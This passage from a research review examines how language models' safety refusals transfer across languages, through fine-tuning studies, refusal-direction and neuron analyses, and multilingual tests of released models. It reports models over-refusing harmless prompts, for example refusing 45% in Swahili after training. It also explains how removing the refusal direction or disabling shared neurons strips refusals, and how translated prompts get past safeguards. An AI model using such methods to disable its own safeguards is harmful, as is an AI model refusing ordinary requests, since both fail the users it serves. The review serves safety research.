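Fine-tuning on Korean helpfulness data quadrupled Qwen's unsafe answers in Korean. Mixing in the English safety examples reversed nearly all of that increase, but did not make Qwen safer than the original model in any of the four languages. The same mixture lowered Llama's rate of unsafe answers below the original model's, by less than one point in Korean and up to 13 points in Swahili. English safety examples alone lowered Llama's rate much further in all four languages, and scores from the second judge, Qwen3 Guard, showed the same result. The two judges' scores for Swahili differ so widely that the size of the gain there is unknown.

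Adding the helpfulness data left the number of safety examples unchanged but reduced their share from 100% to about 2.5%, and much of the benefit in Llama disappeared. In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, a similar share had been enough to make a model much safer in English. The smaller share might be the reason, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments with a fixed number of rare examples. But every target-language example in the mixture showed the model complying, so the model may also have learned to refuse only in English. The runs with safety data alone also used a higher learning rate than those with helpfulness data alone, which could have strengthened the effect of the safety data. A mixture with a few hundred refusals in Korean would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper didn't include one.

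Far fewer helpful examples can also change refusal. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless English requests with answers. They checked that none touched on safety, then used the same model to translate them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on one language at a time and repeated each run three times. Then they sent the models 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of the fine-tuning data. Native speakers had reviewed the translated requests.

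The effects went in different directions:

- Gemma 3 1B became much more willing to comply after fine-tuning in any language except Irish, and its compliance rate often doubled.
- Gemma 3 4B hardly changed in English after fine-tuning on English. After fine-tuning on Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, while fine-tuning in languages other than English generally made it safer in English.
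- Llama 3.2 3B complied more often in English whatever the fine-tuning language, but more often in the fine-tuning language itself only for English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.
- Qwen3 0.6B complied less after fine-tuning in every language except Chinese. It also complied less with harmless requests, so it may simply have got worse at answering.

Testing only in English would be most misleading for Gemma 3 4B, because the English results would suggest that Portuguese fine-tuning had done no harm. Scores on a general knowledge test had no consistent relationship with the change in refusal. Hawkins and colleagues adjusted the models strongly so that any effect would be visible, but refusal also changed in a set of milder runs. All six models are small, and larger ones may be more stable.

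Models also usually started from a lower compliance rate in the other languages than in English. Part of the later rise could therefore come from improved language ability, which let the model give usable answers where it had previously failed to. The outcome for users is the same either way. Fine-tuning that improves a model's Portuguese can enable harmful answers that its weak Portuguese had prevented, so a developer should measure refusal again after adding helpfulness data.

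### No experiment in small steps

None of these studies varies the target language's share of refusal data in small steps, and a brief search found no other study that does. In RefusEU, a language has either no examples or 2,889, so its share is 0%, between 8% and 17%, or 100%. Shen et al. gave a language either a tenth of the data or all of it. Qin et al. and Miao et al. either included a language or left it out, and the mixed SFT runs had no refusals in the target language.

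The smallest known amount of safety data is in Aakanksha and colleagues' 15% mixture. If the safety examples were spread evenly over the six languages, each language had about 900, or 2.6% of the fine-tuning set. This is more than twenty times the 40 Swahili refusals in the invented case, and about two hundred times the three or four examples per language that brought most of the gain in helpfulness for PaLM 2. The curves from English-only experiments, such as Bianchi and colleagues' steps from 100 to 2,000 safety examples, can't be used to estimate the effect of smaller amounts in other languages, because the model in those experiments already understood every request.

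The missing experiment would not be expensive. A researcher could take a pretrained model that has had no safety training, fine-tune it on a fixed set of English refusals and ordinary requests, and add 0, 10, 40, 160 or 640 Swahili refusals, each paired with a harmless Swahili request similar to the refused one. Repeating the series with ten times as much English data would show whether the result depends on the number of Swahili examples or their share of the data. Newer instruction-tuned models are easier to obtain but less suitable, because their developers have already trained them to refuse and seldom disclose in which languages.

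## Evidence from inside the model

Fine-tuning experiments show whether refusal transfers to a language, but not why English refusals carried over well to Latvian in one model and hardly at all to Swahili in another. Researchers look for the reason in activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The model computes them in a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), each using the results of the one before. If harmful requests in English and Swahili produce similar activations in the layers that lead to a refusal, training on English refusals should change the answers in both languages.

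### How researchers measure refusal

Researchers compute the refusal direction, which other developers had removed from RefusEU's starting models, one layer at a time:

direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

If a layer had only two activations, and they averaged (5, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, subtracting the second average from the first would give the direction (4, 0). Only the first activation would track harm. Real layers have thousands of activations, but the calculation is the same.

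The difference alone doesn't prove that the model uses this direction to decide whether to refuse, because harmful requests also differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary, and the direction might track only those differences. Researchers test this by changing the activations while the model is running. If removing the direction stops refusals and adding to it causes more of them, the model's refusals depend on it. Comparing these results with the effect of a random change of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have done the same.

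### One direction in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, measured refusal directions in 14 languages with translations of the same English prompts. They then counted how often models from several families complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the requests in English, 56.6% in Yoruba, and less than 8% in each of the other languages.

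Removing the English direction made the models far more compliant in every language. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked just as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in all the languages in which the models had normally refused. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but only to 28% in Yoruba.

This is strong evidence that the last step before a refusal is largely the same in all these languages, but weaker evidence about fine-tuning data. The models were already trained, and their developers may have taught them to refuse in several languages, so the shared step may not have come from English refusals. The universality in the title is also limited to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses.

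Wang and colleagues attribute the failures in other languages to an earlier step, in which the models separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal directions are roughly parallel across languages, but the activations for harmful and harmless requests are further apart in English than in other languages. The activations for harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two groups. When the researchers shifted these activations towards those of refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had previously answered.

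However, the silhouette score Wang and colleagues use to measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie does not predict refusal well. The score is higher when the two groups are compact and distant from each other. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to its harmful requests forming a compact group, though one that lies close to the harmless requests.

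### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Because Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the measurements in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova removed the direction measured in each language.

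| Language of the requests | No change | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

The raw rates for Bashkir and Tajik are hard to interpret because of a ceiling. Removing the English direction raised compliance by 95 points in English and by only 7 in Tajik, but in Tajik it could not have risen by more than 8. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the rise by the room that was left:

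corrected effect = (rate after − rate before) / (100% − rate before)

A value of 1 means that the model stopped refusing altogether, and 0 means no change. Removing the English direction gives 0.89 in Tajik and 0.81 in Bashkir, so it has a large effect in both languages. Removing the Tajik direction gives 0 in Tajik, and removing the Bashkir direction gives −1.30 in Bashkir, which means the model complied less often.

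Ivanova concludes that directions from English and Belarusian transfer widely, but that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably change refusal in any language. This mostly holds for the Bashkir direction, but removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase. Correcting for the possible increase magnifies noise when that increase is small. In Tajik, a change of one percentage point moves the corrected effect by 0.125. The Belarusian direction's corrected effect of 0.13 in Bashkir comes from a rise of 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

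The Bashkir and Tajik directions might be weak because the model answered about nine in ten harmful requests in these languages. An average over mostly answered requests contains little information about how the model refuses.

The English direction is therefore more informative about these two languages than their own directions are. When Ivanova added it, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The refusal mechanism can evidently work in both languages, but harmful requests seldom activate it. The test doesn't show that the model recognised the harm, because adding the direction pushes the model towards refusing any request.

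These results may not hold generally because they come from a single model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than as a native speaker, and was least confident about Bashkir.

### Connections that languages share

A direction summarises a whole layer in one average, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at individual neurons. In each of ten languages, they identified neurons that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers, and then the connections between such neurons in neighbouring layers. Some of the connections found in English also appeared in the other languages.

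Disabling this small shared set raised Qwen3-8B's unsafe-answer rate from 32.5% to 91.7% on AdvBench-x, a translated set of harmful requests. Disabling a random set of the same size left the rate almost unchanged, at 32.3%. On MultiJail, the rate rose from 43.9% to 79.0%, again with almost no change for the random set. The effect was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate rose from 31.4% to 52.7% on AdvBench-x and from 43.9% to 53.7% on MultiJail.

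Random neurons are a weak comparison because most of them may matter little for any answer. Miao and colleagues therefore also disabled neurons that were individually as important for refusal but did not belong to the identified connections. This raised Qwen's rate on AdvBench-x by 9.3 points, compared with 61.1 for the connected neurons. The exact sizes of these effects deserve less trust, because disabling all the connections found in each language, including the shared ones, raised the rate only to 82.7%, which is less than disabling the shared ones alone did.

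Languages that shared more connections with English were also safer to begin with. Similarly, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that high-resource languages share more of their safety neurons with one another than low-resource languages do, and that strengthening these neurons helps more in languages with a larger overlap.

### English data alone and English data with translations

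If languages share the machinery of refusal, English refusals might be enough to train it for all of them. Miao and colleagues tested this by training only the connections that carry refusal in English, once on English data and once on English data together with translations into other languages. These are the average unsafe-answer rates over the test languages:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | English data only | English data and translations |
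|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |

Training on English data alone removed about two thirds of Gemma's unsafe answers and three quarters of Qwen's on AdvBench-x. On MultiJail, it seems to have made Qwen worse, but elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's unsafe-answer rate before training as 28.1% instead of 15.2%, and compared with 28.1%, English data helped slightly. Training with translations gave the lowest rate in every row of the table. Miao and colleagues conclude that high-resource data contain useful knowledge about safety, but that this knowledge doesn't reliably transfer to other languages without target-language data to anchor it.

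An earlier study with a similar design, *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), gave more erratic results. The researchers trained neurons in a different part of the network, the attention layers, which move information between words. They translated their English set of 802 harmful requests with refusals into each of the other languages.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | English data only | English data and translations |
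|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 15.6% | 12.2% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 19.9% | 21.7% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench-x | 30.2% | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 31.5% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

English-only training made Gemma much less safe here but safer in Miao and colleagues' experiment, so the language of the data can't fully explain the failure. The settings of each run and which parts of the model are trained probably matter too.

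The translations consistently helped, but they also multiplied the amount of data, and neither study tested an equal amount of additional English data. Part of the gain also did not depend on training the right neurons. When Zhang and colleagues used the translated data to train randomly chosen neurons, Gemma's rate on AdvBench-x still fell from 7.8% to 1.5%, and Llama's from 30.2% to 5.2%.

The anchor can be in a language other than the target. When Llama was trained on every language except Bengali, its unsafe-answer rate in Bengali fell from 65.7% to 12.8% on one benchmark and from 72.9% to 15.2% on the other. Miao and colleagues' results for omitted languages also support this. As in the experiments on helpfulness, variety can partly replace data in the target language. The minimum amount of data needed is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues used all 802 translations for each included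 language, about twenty times the 40 Swahili examples in the invented case.

### When English training helps another language

Miao and colleagues also derive a condition for transfer. Training lowers a loss, which here measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired refusal. The gradient of the loss describes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters against it. Let g be the gradient for English refusals and h the gradient for refusals in the target language, both restricted to the shared connections. After one small training step, the loss in the target language changes by about

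−η · (g·h + α · |h|²)

Here η is the learning rate, α is the weight of the target examples relative to the English ones, and g·h measures how closely the two gradients agree. If they agree, English examples lower the loss in the target language too. If they are unrelated, g·h is zero and only the target examples help. If they conflict, English training makes refusal in the target language less likely, which could explain the cases where it raised the unsafe-answer rate.

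Suppose both gradients have length 1 and the target examples have a weight of 1%. With an agreement of 0.8, the bracket equals 0.81, of which English contributes 0.80. With no agreement, it equals 0.01, so refusal in the target language improves 81 times more slowly. The target examples directly contribute only 0.01 in either case. To have a large effect, they would have to change the model so that the gradients agree more, and the English examples would then produce most of the improvement. The formula describes a single step, so it can't show whether this happens.

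As indirect support, Miao and colleagues compared how the shared neurons respond to harm in English and in the other languages. In every language, these neurons' responses agreed with their English responses more than random neurons' did. The agreement was generally stronger in languages with more pretraining text. It was weaker in languages such as Nepali, which may depend more on examples of their own.

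### Hidden states in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found much less overlap in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and computed a direction from unsafe and safe prompts in each language. They then calculated how much of the English direction r the target direction t retains:

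retained share = (r·t) / (r·r)

The share is 100% if the two directions are identical and 0% if they are unrelated. In the middle of the network (layer 16), it was below 10% for every combination of model and language in the main results except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. There, the Swahili direction was moderately similar to the English one (a cosine of 0.46, where 1 means parallel) and about 0.59 times as long, which together give the 27%. In Mistral, the share for Swahili was −7%.

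Native speakers also adapted the literal translations to local culture. The adapted prompts gave almost the same direction as the literal ones, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95, so the poor match with English was not limited to culturally specific wording. In one example, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent Swahili. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understand such requests but do not connect them to refusal.

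Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Their main analysis covers the geometry of the activations rather than the models' answers, and they altered no activations, so the analysis does not prove that the weak overlap causes unsafe answers. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the geometry before any judgment of harm. Measuring at one layer can miss an overlap at another. In Ivanova's experiment, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at the standard layer but most similar to it in later layers.

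A rough check on behaviour gives the geometric explanation little support. Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase in English or the target language. The average probability was about 1%. Hausa had the highest, at 3.6%, although it had retained almost none of the English direction. The probability in Swahili was only 0.2%. These figures are averaged over the models and leave out refusals that are worded differently, so they don't refute the explanation either.

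### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model's activations might encode that a Swahili request is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed *LASA* for this case. They compared activations for the same requests in several languages and found that the activations cluster by language in early and late layers, but that requests with the same meaning lie close together in a middle layer. They trained a small classifier to detect harm at that middle layer, then trained the model to use the classifier's output when it answers. All the training data were in English, Chinese and Korean.

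On MultiJail, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 56% of Swahili requests before training. LASA lowered this to 13%, while training with six ordinary methods left it between 44% and 57%, depending on which was used. On a second benchmark, LASA lowered the rate from 86% to 25%, compared with 56% or more for the other methods. LASA also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's Swahili rate on MultiJail from 46% to 8%, compared with 19% for the best ordinary methods. In Bengali on the second benchmark, however, Llama's rate was 17% with LASA and 15% with two of the ordinary methods.

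None of the methods used any Swahili examples, so the training method made the difference, as in Qin and colleagues' self-distillation experiments. The model already had information about harm in Swahili, but ordinary training did not connect it to refusal.

How well the classifier detects harm in Swahili depends on the model's general ability in the language. Across the Qwen2.5 models, Yang and colleagues found that the classifier's accuracy rises with Swahili scores on a knowledge test and then levels off. Their curve fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.988), but it has three adjustable parameters and was fitted to only a few model sizes. The general trend is still plausible.

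### Features that also carry language

Other measurements complicate the idea of one shared mechanism. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. In three models and eight languages, they selected the five features at each layer that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one.

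In Llama and Gemma, languages shared these features most in the middle layers, though the features predicted the answer best in the late layers. Languages shared the most features in Qwen, even in the late layers. In the late layers of all three models, English shared the least with other languages. This seems to contradict the finding that English directions work everywhere, and it differs from *Sparse Weight Editing*, in which English neurons overlapped relatively well with those of several languages. But the methods measure different things. Two languages can have parallel average directions even if their five most predictive features differ, and five features are a small sample.

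Safety features can also be tied to the language of the answer. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar suppressed features linked to harmful answers in Hindi, Llama and Qwen gave fewer harmful answers but also wrote much less of their text in Hindi. Gemma, whose safety features were nearly independent of its language features, kept answering in Hindi. Such a link might be one reason the smaller Llama model in RefusEU often switched languages after refusal training, though the study did not test that.

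### A hypothesis about how much data is needed

Together these studies suggest why fine-tuning results conflict. Little target data is needed when the model already maps target inputs onto the features that trigger the behaviour. English training then strengthens the response to those features, and the target examples only have to correct the mapping for some inputs. If a language hardly activates the features, training has to build the mapping from target examples, which takes more of them. If the model can't understand the language, it extracts little meaning from the input that could be mapped onto the features.

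The hypothesis resembles Alloula and colleagues' idea that a group's share of the data matters more when the model represents the group differently. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that shared neurons underlie the transfer of reduced toxicity. It suggests that training on target requests could help even without target refusals. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes one such method, by Bu and colleagues, which trains a model to represent a prompt consistently across languages. According to the review, this method needs no answers in the target languages.

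The evidence that shared refusal features reduce the need for target data is incomplete. Most of the models had already been through safety training, so shared features could be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause. Languages with more shared features also tend to have more pretraining text, and the model usually understands them better. Either could reduce the need for target data without any special role for refusal features. These studies concern refusal in chat. They don't identify features behind helpfulness or cover agents that refuse in words but still issue a harmful command.

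Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by measuring the overlap before refusal training in several languages that the model understands about equally well, then running the small-step experiment proposed for Swahili refusals in each language. The hypothesis would be wrong, or at least of little use, if languages with a large overlap needed as many examples as those with a small one. It would also be doubtful if 40 examples produced reliable refusals in a language with almost no overlap, and the overlap stayed low afterwards.

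A second test would disable the shared connections after fine-tuning the model on a few examples in the target language. If the model still refused in that language but stopped refusing in English, the examples would have created a separate mechanism instead of linking the language to the existing one. Researchers would also have to check the model's responses to harmless requests and the quality of its answers.

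## Tests of released models in many languages

Most of the fine-tuning experiments used small models and training data that the researchers chose. Tests of released models show how well refusal works in the systems people use, but the models' developers chose the training data and seldom describe it. The broadest recent test is MSafeTemp, the set of prompt templates that Neuwinger and colleagues used to compare over-refusal in Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B.

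### English results can mislead in both directions

Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 direct harmful requests in English from HarmBench and translated the templates into 59 other languages. They also set aside 500 harmful English prompts for testing from WildGuardMix, where nearly all prompts hide the request in a story or a role, and translated the templates into 43 languages. Another model, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the answers. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to the original English prompts and to the translated ones, and how often it refused harmless versions of the HarmBench prompts.

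| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
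| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% | 5.3% |

Olmo gave no unsafe answers on HarmBench in English. Llama was least safe in English, and whether Gemma was safer in English than in other languages depended on the prompts.

Neuwinger and colleagues also filled the templates for the translated prompts with new harmful terms, which may be easier to refuse than the original ones. A smaller Apertus model with 8 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of the original English prompts and 5.5% of the refilled English templates. The new terms could also explain part of Llama's drop from 13.0% to 5.3%. The comparison for Olmo 3 7B is cleaner because it uses refilled templates in every language. Olmo gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of the prompts in English and an average of 21.5% over all the languages.

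The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B rejudged a sample of answers from two of the smaller models and confirmed fewer than half of the unsafe verdicts, mostly because the main judge, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also counts partial help as unsafe. But wherever GPT-OSS-Safeguard had found a clear gap between English and translated prompts, Llama found one in the same direction.

Over-refusal is also uncertain because the safety experts called 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong. They endorsed 65% and were unsure about most of the rest. Even if 19% of the prompts labeled harmless were harmful and GPT-OSS refused all of those, it would still have refused about 16% of the others.

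Each template also had two paraphrases in the same language. On WildGuardMix, all seven models in the comparison gave unsafe answers to the paraphrases more often than to the main version, by up to 3.7 points. They did not show this pattern on HarmBench, where a paraphrase mostly restates a plain request.

### The rarest languages are not always the least safe

The rates of unsafe answers behind the 59-language averages vary widely by language. Olmo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to 38.6% of translated HarmBench prompts in Korean, 35.9% in Thai and 34.6% in Arabic. Its rates were far lower in French (8.5%) and Chinese (10.2%), but also in Amharic (5.8%) and Welsh (4.1%). Llama 3.1 8B had its highest rates in Nepali, Bengali and Korean, all close to 31%, and one of its lowest in Irish, at 4.6%.

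One plausible reason is that Olmo's Korean is good enough for it to carry out a harmful request but not for its English refusals to transfer, while its Welsh is often too poor for it to write a usable answer. If so, unsafe answers would be most common in languages where a model is moderately capable. Neuwinger and colleagues did not label whether the models understood the prompts, so the low rate of unsafe answers in Welsh could also be a real success. Apertus 8B does not fit the pattern, since its highest rates were in Amharic (31.8%) and Yoruba (26.7%).

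### Local harms that translation misses

Translated prompts usually keep the references in the English original. To replace them, Neuwinger and colleagues had a model write a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organisations, events and institutions. They then put local names into the translated templates that had a suitable place for one, which was only about 27% of them. For example, a request to deny an atrocity could name one from the country's own history.

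Five of seven models gave fewer unsafe answers to the localised HarmBench prompts, which used local names, than to the translated ones, and six of seven did so on WildGuardMix. Apertus 8B was among the exceptions.

When the researchers changed only the name in a request, local and generic terms produced unsafe answers about equally often. But of the requests that failed with at least one kind of term, only 40% to 45% failed with both. A test that used only translated prompts would therefore miss many failures.

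It is less clear that local knowledge explains the mismatch in results between local and generic terms. Exchanging one generic term for another also changed the result in many templates, so some of the mismatch may come from changing any word at all. Testing a single set of terms per template also missed roughly half of the templates that could fail. Separating the two causes would require comparing the local-generic mismatch with the mismatch between two sets of generic terms.

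The method also can't find harms that have no English counterpart, because every template began as an English prompt. It would never produce the question about the Badjao that a Filipino speaker wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues. Prompts written for a region can fill this gap. *IndicSafe* gave each of ten models 6,000 prompts grounded in South Asian culture, in 12 languages. Overall, 18.7% of answers were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. The models differed widely. Qwen gave unsafe answers to 49.5% of the prompts and Mistral to 45.5%, while 84% of Grok 3's answers and 79% of Llama 4's were safe. Claude Sonnet refused 27%, but that figure covers both harmful and harmless prompts, so many of the refusals may have been correct.

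### Training on 44 languages and testing on 60

Neuwinger and colleagues also used their templates as training data, expanding another 2,000 WildGuardMix prompts into 44 languages. The full SFT set had about 208,000 refusals, 201,000 answers to harmless prompts that mostly resembled the harmful ones, and 1.85 million general instructions. They weighted the data so that refusals made up about 10% of training.

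They trained Apertus on the whole set, and Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples. If refusals were spread evenly across languages, the sample would contain between 800 and 1,000 per language, and each language's refusals would make up about 0.2% of the data. That is close to the number per language in Aakanksha and colleagues' mixture, but less than a tenth of the share of the data. With 128 examples per batch, a refusal in any given language would appear about once every three or four batches, though each batch would contain around a dozen refusals across all languages.

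After SFT came DPO on the model's own answers. The table gives average rates on HarmBench prompts outside English for three released chat models:

| Model | Unsafe: released | Unsafe: SFT | Unsafe: SFT and DPO | Over-refusal: released | Over-refusal: SFT | Over-refusal: SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
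| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

SFT accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe answers but made all three models refuse more harmless requests. DPO then reversed much of that increase. Of the 58,272 DPO pairs for Apertus, 91% taught it to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal, because after SFT it seldom gave the harmful answers needed for the other kind of pair. Most of the over-refusal after SFT was partial or hedged answers rather than complete refusals.

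Olmo refused more harmless prompts after training only in languages other than English. It refused about 10% of harmless English prompts before and after training, but its rate in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Llama's Swahili rate barely changed (5.8% before, 5.6% after), although both models trained on the same kind of mixture. Apparently, the same refusals in a language can teach one model to recognise harm and another to refuse nearly half of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mathematical ability also declined, with Llama's score on a test of school maths problems falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

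Sixteen of the 60 test languages were absent from the training data. Refusal transferred to them almost completely:

| Model | Included languages, before | Included languages, after | Left-out languages, before | Left-out languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |

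Many of the left-out languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian is very similar to Croatian and Serbian, Galician to Portuguese, and spoken Urdu to Hindi. For Apertus, most of the remaining gap comes from Zulu and Hausa. After training, it still gave unsafe answers to 9.7% of harmful requests in Zulu and 6.9% in Hausa, against an average of 1.4% in the other 14 left-out languages. In Swahili and Yoruba, which were in the training data, the rates were 1.4% and 1.2%. Swahili and Zulu are both Bantu languages, so a relative in the training data is not always enough.

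Including a language in the training data did not guarantee safer answers in that language either. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% after training that included Amharic. The increase may be noise, since the judge could score fewer than 30 of the trained Olmo's answers in at least one language.

One of two further runs started from the pretrained-only version of Apertus 8B, so its refusals could not be the return of an earlier behaviour. After SFT and DPO, its unsafe-answer rate was 1.5%, almost the same as the chat model's. But the researchers reported separate results for the left-out languages only for the chat models, so transfer to new languages may still depend on earlier safety training.

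The other run left out the general instructions, which raised the refusals' share of the training from about 10% to 40%. After SFT, Apertus 8B gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 3.3% for the full mixture. The newer Apertus 1.5 did slightly worse without the general instructions, at 4.1% compared with 3.6%. Quadrupling the share of refusals therefore hardly changed the rate of unsafe answers, which fits Dong and colleagues' finding for chat data. But with 208,000 refusals there was little left to gain, so this result can't be used to predict what happens with only 40 refusals.

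### What safety training costs in helpfulness

A refusal rate doesn't measure whether an answer that complies leaves out half of what the user needed. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for such losses by comparing four released models with versions that had the refusal direction removed. They gave both versions 300 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts per language, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is the percentage of comparisons that the version without refusals won, with ties counted as half. A score of 50 means the two versions are equally helpful.

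| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference | Difference for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The other languages were Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use these languages consistently give up more for safety than English speakers do. Their data clearly support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but barely support it for Llama and show the opposite for Qwen3.

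Even for Gemma and Qwen2.5, "cost" is a misleading name. Their scores are below 50 in every language, so the judge generally found the safety-trained version more helpful, though by a smaller margin outside English. Removing the refusal direction also harms a model in other ways. For example, Gemma's average on a set of general tests dropped from 66.0 to 62.2. The difference between languages is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. On prompts with no sensitive content, that difference shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so most of it seems to come from how the models handle sensitive topics.

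Some of the loss came from over-refusal. Gemma refused 22% of the hardest prompts in English, 33% in Korean and 53% in Vietnamese. Refusals were rare on easier prompts and explained little of the difference. The safety-trained models' answers to these prompts more often lacked practical steps or covered less of the question.

Yoon and colleagues also replicated the comparison from scratch, with training data whose languages they knew. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base twice. Both training sets contained the same 60,000 instructions, divided evenly among English and the five other languages. To one they added 20,000 ordinary instructions in the same languages, and to the other 20,000 safety examples in English only, which made up a quarter of that set. In this experiment English bore the highest cost, 57.9, while Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai scored between 39.5 and 43.8. (The models' Korean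 was too broken to judge.)

Yoon and colleagues note that the released Qwen3 32B has the same pattern, and they attribute it to safety behaviour being triggered less outside English. If so, English-only safety data would make a model more cautious mainly in English. But the two training sets differ in language as well as in safety content. Also, scores well below 50 in the other four languages mean that the judge preferred the safety-trained model there, and missing caution alone would not explain that preference. Perhaps the English safety set had better written answers than the multilingual set.

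### West African languages

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on harmful requests in English and four Nigerian languages. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about two million speakers and is almost absent from language datasets.

The order of the four languages matches the amount of text online in each, but there were only 14 requests per language, so a single answer changes the rate by seven points. The 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 61% for five refusals out of 14 and 33% to 79% for eight, so the order could easily be due to chance.

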